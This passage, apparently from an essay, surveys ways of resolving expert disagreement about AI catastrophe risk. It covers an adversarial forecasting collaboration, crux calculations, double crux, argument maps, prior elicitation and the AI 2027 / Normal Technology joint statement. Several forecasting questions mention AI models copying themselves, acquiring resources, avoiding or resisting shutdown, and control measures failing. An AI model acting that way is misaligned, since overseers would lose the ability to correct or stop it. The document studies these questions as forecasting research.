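The study's participants were 11 skeptics, who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament, and 11 concerned people, whom the researchers expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned people were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. The study didn't compare research fields, so it can't show whether, say, mathematicians and machine-learning researchers misunderstand each other.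 But it is a good test of whether explanation removes a large disagreement.

The skeptics began by reading a series of essays on AI risk by Holden Karnofsky. Participants then argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On each call, the pair summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes. Most of the skeptics also attended three question sessions with AI risk experts.

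| | Skeptics (median) | Concerned (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Chance of AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of "powerful AI" by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Catastrophe" here means extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. "Powerful AI" means AI that outperforms people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant areas. "Severe harm" also includes a large fall in population or well-being.

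Six concerned participants lowered their estimates of catastrophe and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because of how the public and policymakers were responding to AI after GPT-4's release. So the skeptics' arguments probably account for only part of the small move from 25% to 20%.

At the end, everyone listed the best arguments on each side. The concerned participants gave the skeptics' case much as the skeptics did: many unprecedented things would have to go wrong, killing everyone is hard, and the arguments for danger are mostly theoretical. For the concerned side, the skeptics listed the difficulty of alignment and companies' incentives to be careless. They also listed the argument that we should be very cautious about extreme dangers even if they are unlikely, which the concerned participants had emphasized much less.

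This is good evidence that inferential distance isn't the whole cause. If the skeptics had mainly been missing steps in the argument, 80 hours should have moved their median by more than 0.02 percentage points. But someone can summarize an argument without learning to think in its terms, as Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge, and some participants complained that the other group misunderstood them. In a stricter test, judges would guess whether a skeptic or a concerned person had written each summary.

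The institute also chose people who disagreed strongly, and the skeptics had already been through four months of argument, so they were unlikely to include anyone whom a good explanation would have persuaded. In Gates's interviews, by contrast, many machine-learning researchers who had never heard of alignment accepted one of its main arguments within minutes. Inferential distance may explain a fair amount of disagreement among newcomers to the subject but much less among people who have studied it.

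Scientists in adversarial collaborations also often report mixed results. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Scientists can often run an experiment together, which is rarely an option for people arguing about a catastrophe by 2100.

### How much one question could settle

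The study's organizers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about events that might happen by 2030. For the most promising, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The organizers could then work out how likely each person should think a catastrophe is if the event doesn't happen:

P(catastrophe if no event) = [P(catastrophe) − P(event) × P(catastrophe if event)] / [1 − P(event)]

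Suppose Nina thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe. She gives some warning sign a 30% chance of appearing, and would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 35% if it did. If it doesn't appear, she should lower her estimate to (0.20 − 0.30 × 0.35) / 0.70, or 13.6%. Omar starts at 0.1%, gives the warning sign a 5% chance of appearing, and would raise his estimate to 1% if it did.

| | Now | If the sign appears | If it doesn't |
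|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 20% | 35% | 13.6% |
| Omar | 0.1% | 1% | 0.05% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19.9 | 34.0 | 13.5 |

How much we should expect the gap to shrink depends on whose odds we use:

- On Nina's odds, the expected gap is 0.30 × 34.0 + 0.70 × 13.5, or about 19.7 points. That is 1% smaller than now.
- On Omar's odds, it is 0.05 × 34.0 + 0.95 × 13.5, or about 14.5 points. That is 27% smaller.

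The two answers differ because nobody can consistently expect new evidence to move their own estimate in a particular direction. Nina expects her own estimate to stay at 20% on average, so she expects the gap to shrink only because Omar will become slightly more worried. Omar expects to stay at 0.1% on average and Nina to fall to about 14.6%. They could agree that this is an excellent question to investigate while each privately expects only the other's estimate to change on average.

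Rosenberg and colleagues compromised by taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds. This method would give Nina and Omar's warning sign a probability of about 13%, and the gap would then shrink by about 19%.

The real cruxes did worse. The best one was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of one skeptic and one concerned person, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap, or about 5%. (Multiplying out the pair's published probabilities gives about 1.0 points.) The gap would shrink mainly if METR found nothing, because the concerned participants would then be less worried. If METR did find these abilities, the median skeptic's estimate would rise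 only from 0.1% to 1%.

Even this question may be ambiguous. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought one of the detailed criteria was much harder to meet than the others and would take a team of human engineers. Two people could therefore give the event different probabilities because they pictured different achievements.

The method also limits how much any one crux can narrow the disagreement. An answer that arrives by 2030 leaves 70 years in which a catastrophe could still happen. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% also can't consistently believe they have more than a 10% chance of later moving above 1%. The small numbers show that one near-term event won't settle the dispute. Several events together might resolve more of it, but participants didn't forecast combinations.

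### What each group counted as evidence

The cruxes revealed more about people's assumptions than about how to end the disagreement. For both groups, the most informative question about the period to 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers, one of whom was Ngo, halved their risk estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median skeptic's wouldn't change. The median skeptic's estimate would rise to 1% if the typical superforecaster came to see at least a 5% chance of extinction.

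Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly took a change of mind among their peers as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared, so the deference needn't be blind. But that inference requires trust in the other person's reasoning, and neither group trusted the other's very much.

The two groups also disagreed about how much a theoretical solution to alignment would matter. In a second question, participants estimated the chance that by 2030 someone would find a theoretical solution that most people who had thought about it carefully agreed should work. Both groups' median estimate was 5%. If such a solution were found, the median concerned participant would lower their risk estimate from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic wouldn't change theirs. This difference may be partly because experts chosen by the concerned side would decide whether the solution counted. If participants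 had been asked only how likely such a solution was, the results would have shown the same median in both groups and missed this difference.

The groups also started from different reference classes. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes extinction within decades unlikely. The concerned participants thought about how more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after people arrived. They were also more willing to rely on arguments with several steps, which the skeptics thought had little use in forecasting.

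The skeptics' assumptions could come from their practice at forecasting. In one well-known forecasting project, the average question stayed open for 214 days, and most things don't change much in that time. Forecasters who work through hundreds of such questions might learn from them, as from Kuhn's exemplars, that predictions of dramatic change usually fail. Alternatively, people who already distrust dramatic predictions may be more likely to become superforecasters. Rosenberg and colleagues list professional training, knowledge of AI, personality and social incentives as possible causes, but their study can't separate them.

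### Double crux

Most researchers don't have eight weeks and a team of moderators. A simpler method is double crux, which the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organization that runs workshops on reasoning, teaches to pairs of people who disagree. A double crux is a second claim that they also disagree about, and that could change either person's mind about the first. Sabien, in *Double Crux*, describes five steps, which Ana and Carla could use for their dispute about whether a model's good behavior will last:

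1. They find a disagreement. Ana gives a 75% chance that the behavior will last, and Carla gives 40%.
2. They make it concrete by agreeing on the model, the gain in capability and what would count as bad behavior.
3. Each lists the beliefs that would change her mind if they turned out to be false, and they compare lists. They might both have written down a belief about whether models with fragile good behavior usually slip up in tests.
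4. Each imagines learning the answer and checks whether her view would really change.
5. If it wouldn't, they look for another crux.

In Sabien's account, they have succeeded if they accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the model. For instance, they might agree that if fragile models usually slip up, this model's clean record is reassuring. Researchers could then look for evidence by deliberately training models whose good behavior breaks down in particular situations and seeing how often testers notice.

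Double crux could be good at exposing tacit priors, because people have to ask why an argument that seems decisive to one of them doesn't persuade the other. For example, someone might accept every fact about the harm from climate change but not care about cutting emissions, because they think things are already so bad that only large-scale engineering of the climate would help. The other person would never discover this by presenting more facts about the harm.

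There is little evidence about how often the method works. When CFAR first published an explanation of the method, it described the execution as "somewhat in flux", and Sabien wrote in a later chapter that the method "has yet to receive formal study". Instructors have seen it completely resolve some disagreements, but mostly between colleagues who already knew the method very well.

Critics object that complicated beliefs usually rest on many considerations, so two people will rarely find one that would change both their minds. The adversarial collaboration supports this objection, since the two groups' most informative questions were almost entirely different. One of Sabien's readers complained that people search their own beliefs for a crux when they should be reading a textbook. The reader had watched several people with no medical knowledge use double crux on a question comparable to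 whether a surgeon was cutting correctly.

In *Anti-debate Daniel Kokotajlo and Dean Ball on AI policy*, Boeree describes an event that used another format, which she calls experimental. Two opponents made the best case for each other's views, criticized their own arguments and then looked for a solution they could share. Participants in the adversarial collaboration could already state the other side's case, so people might learn more from criticizing their own case than from stating their opponents'.

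### Argument maps

In 2019 Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, an argument map of disputed claims, such as whether advanced AI will pursue goals and whether progress will come in sudden jumps. Arrows connect each claim to the scenarios and research plans it supports. A reader who rejects a plan can follow the arrows backward to the first claim they doubt.

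A map helps distinguish people who agree for different reasons. The two experts in the earlier example both saw a 10% chance of catastrophe, but one expected dangerous goals and a good response, while the other expected safe goals and a poor response. They would therefore take opposite positions on the map.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, extended Cottier and Shah's diagram into a much larger model. Its 2022 report covers routes to advanced AI, how quickly AI might improve, whether trained networks become optimizers themselves, and how people might lose control. MTAIR's software can also store a probability for each claim, so users can change a probability and see how it affects the conclusion.

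MTAIR's model begins with analogies and general prior beliefs about intelligence, such as what human evolution suggests about how hard it is to make a mind more capable. Most arguments about AI leave these out. Two people who weight the evolution analogy differently could use the model to see how much of their later disagreement comes from that difference.

Neither group seems to have tested whether people who use these maps understand each other better. In 2004, Tim van Gelder and colleagues found that students improved substantially on a critical thinking test during a one-semester course built around argument mapping. That is encouraging, but finding the structure of someone else's argument is different from discovering your own assumptions. Whoever draws the map decides which claims appear on it and how to word them. LeCun and Russell might both agree with a box labeled "AI has goals"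 but mean different things by it.

### Asking experts for their priors

Statisticians have more formal ways to find out what an expert believes. They usually ask about things someone could observe, because people find it hard to give probabilities for abstract quantities. A typical session has four steps:

1. The organizers define the quantity exactly and let experts practice on questions whose answers they can check.
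2. Each expert privately gives a best guess, and then a range they are, say, 90% sure contains the answer.
3. The organizers fit a probability curve to these numbers and show the expert what else it implies, in case some of it seems absurd.
4. The experts discuss their reasons and answer again.

Imaginary results can reveal how firmly someone holds a belief. Suppose that Fay and Hugo both expect 60% of the models that pass a certain test to keep behaving well after a large gain in capability. The organizers ask what they would expect of the next model if they had seen ten and all ten had kept behaving well. Fay says 80% and Hugo says 64%. If each treats their prior as if it came from n earlier models, the standard formula is:

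new estimate = (0.6 × n + 10) / (n + 10)

Fay's answer implies an n of 10, while Hugo's implies 90. Both said 60%, but Hugo would need nine times as much evidence to change his mind by the same amount. He may never have thought about this before someone asked. Someone like Carla might lower her estimate after ten successes. No value of n can produce that answer, so the organizers would learn that she interprets good behavior in some other way.

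These methods work reasonably well for questions whose answers people can eventually check. One version, by the risk analyst Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who did well on test questions. In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies that used it, testing the weights on questions they had held back. In 26 of the studies, the weighted answers did better than a simple average on a combined measure of accuracy and precision. Nobody can look up the answers to test questions about superintelligence, but fine-tuning experiments like those of Chen and colleagues could provide some test questions about generalization.

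MIT Sloan describes a study of AI risk that used the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgments over several rounds to find where they agree and disagree. The experts rated 24 kinds of risk for the period from 2025 to 2030, first assuming that organizations and governments carried on as they were, and then that they made cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Such ratings can show which dangers worry experts, but not much about how experts think training works.

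A single probability can also hide how much someone thinks they don't know. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from the Georgetown University think tank CSET, gives the example of a die that has a star on one side and may have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 but could be as high as 4/6. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk is mostly of this kind, and that people could communicate it with two numbers, called belief and plausibility. One researcher who says 30% might mean 25% to 35%, while another might mean 5% to 80%, and they would probably respond very differently to a surprising experiment.

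### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

In April 2025 two groups published widely read and apparently opposite accounts of the future. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, described a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, argued that AI would change the world gradually. That July, people from both sides spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

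In November 2025, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists 11 points of agreement. They thought AI might beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They also agreed that alignment is unsolved, that current AIs shouldn't control critical systems, that developers should be open about their safety measures, and that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

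The most interesting agreement was about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best people can do, but faster and cheaper. Both sides accepted that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that it wouldn't be one if that happened within the next decade. Sabien counts shared if-then statements like these as success, although the two sides still disagreed "wildly" about the long run.

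They mainly disagreed about whether the condition would be met. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expected progress to accelerate dramatically once AIs fully automated AI research, and their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033. (Their organization, the AI Futures Project, sharply shortened its forecasts in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.) Narayanan and Kapoor thought nobody could develop strong AGI in a laboratory, because a system would have to learn by acting in the real world, which takes time.

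The two sides disagree partly because they think of strong AGI differently. Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a property of a system together with its surroundings, while the other side thinks a company could build it first and release it later. Both sides agreed that AI is less useful in practice than high benchmark scores suggest, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought the gap was much larger.

The two sides also still disagreed about safety. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that other ways of controlling AI would help even if alignment failed. The *AI 2027* team agreed about weaker systems but expected such controls to fail as AI became increasingly superhuman. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the team disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control without alignment is enough.

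The joint statement is a useful case because Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists, as is Nicholas Carlini, who brought the group together and wrote the first draft. Their shared technical knowledge probably made it easier to agree about benchmarks, but they still had different expectations about what happens once AI can do AI research. The group planned to work on measurements that would show early which future was coming. If both sides already understand each other, these measurements would be more useful than further explanation.

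### Assumptions that stay hidden

All these methods depend on people giving meaningful answers to questions they may never have considered. In the adversarial collaboration, participants imagined that AIs had killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said this would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. When the organizers asked for about an hour's thought, the median was 17%, lower than the group's estimate without those events. Participants seem to have worked out an answer when asked, instead of reporting a belief they already had. They may have thought about the events themselves at first and only later about how governments would respond.

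People can also be wrong about how they would react. Concerned participants often said that particular policies wouldn't change their estimates much, yet a few lowered their estimates substantially when policymakers began paying attention to AI. If the organizers had only asked participants to predict their reactions, they would have missed how much weight those few put on politics.

Tacit priors can affect how people understand a question. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of asking whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who expects dangerous AI may picture a system that fights off powerful governments, while someone who doesn't may picture one that only technically meets the definition. They might answer differently and still react the same way to any particular event.

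Assumptions that both sides share are harder to find, because nobody challenges them. Kapoor and colleagues all expected that in early 2029 AIs still wouldn't be able to discover new science independently. A search for disagreements alone would have missed this.

These methods work best on what Collins calls relational tacit knowledge, which people leave unsaid because nobody has asked. They brought out which reference classes people use, how far they trust theory and whose judgment they respect. They work less well on a sense of resemblance picked up over years of practice. An interviewer can ask a researcher how similar a new model is to earlier ones, but the researcher may not know which features made it seem similar.

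Researchers could identify some tacit priors by comparing how people expect evidence to change their views with how it actually does. They could ask colleagues how a particular result would change their estimates, wait a few weeks, then show them the real result and ask for new estimates. If someone's estimate moved much more or less than predicted, the researchers would have found an assumption that the person couldn't have stated.
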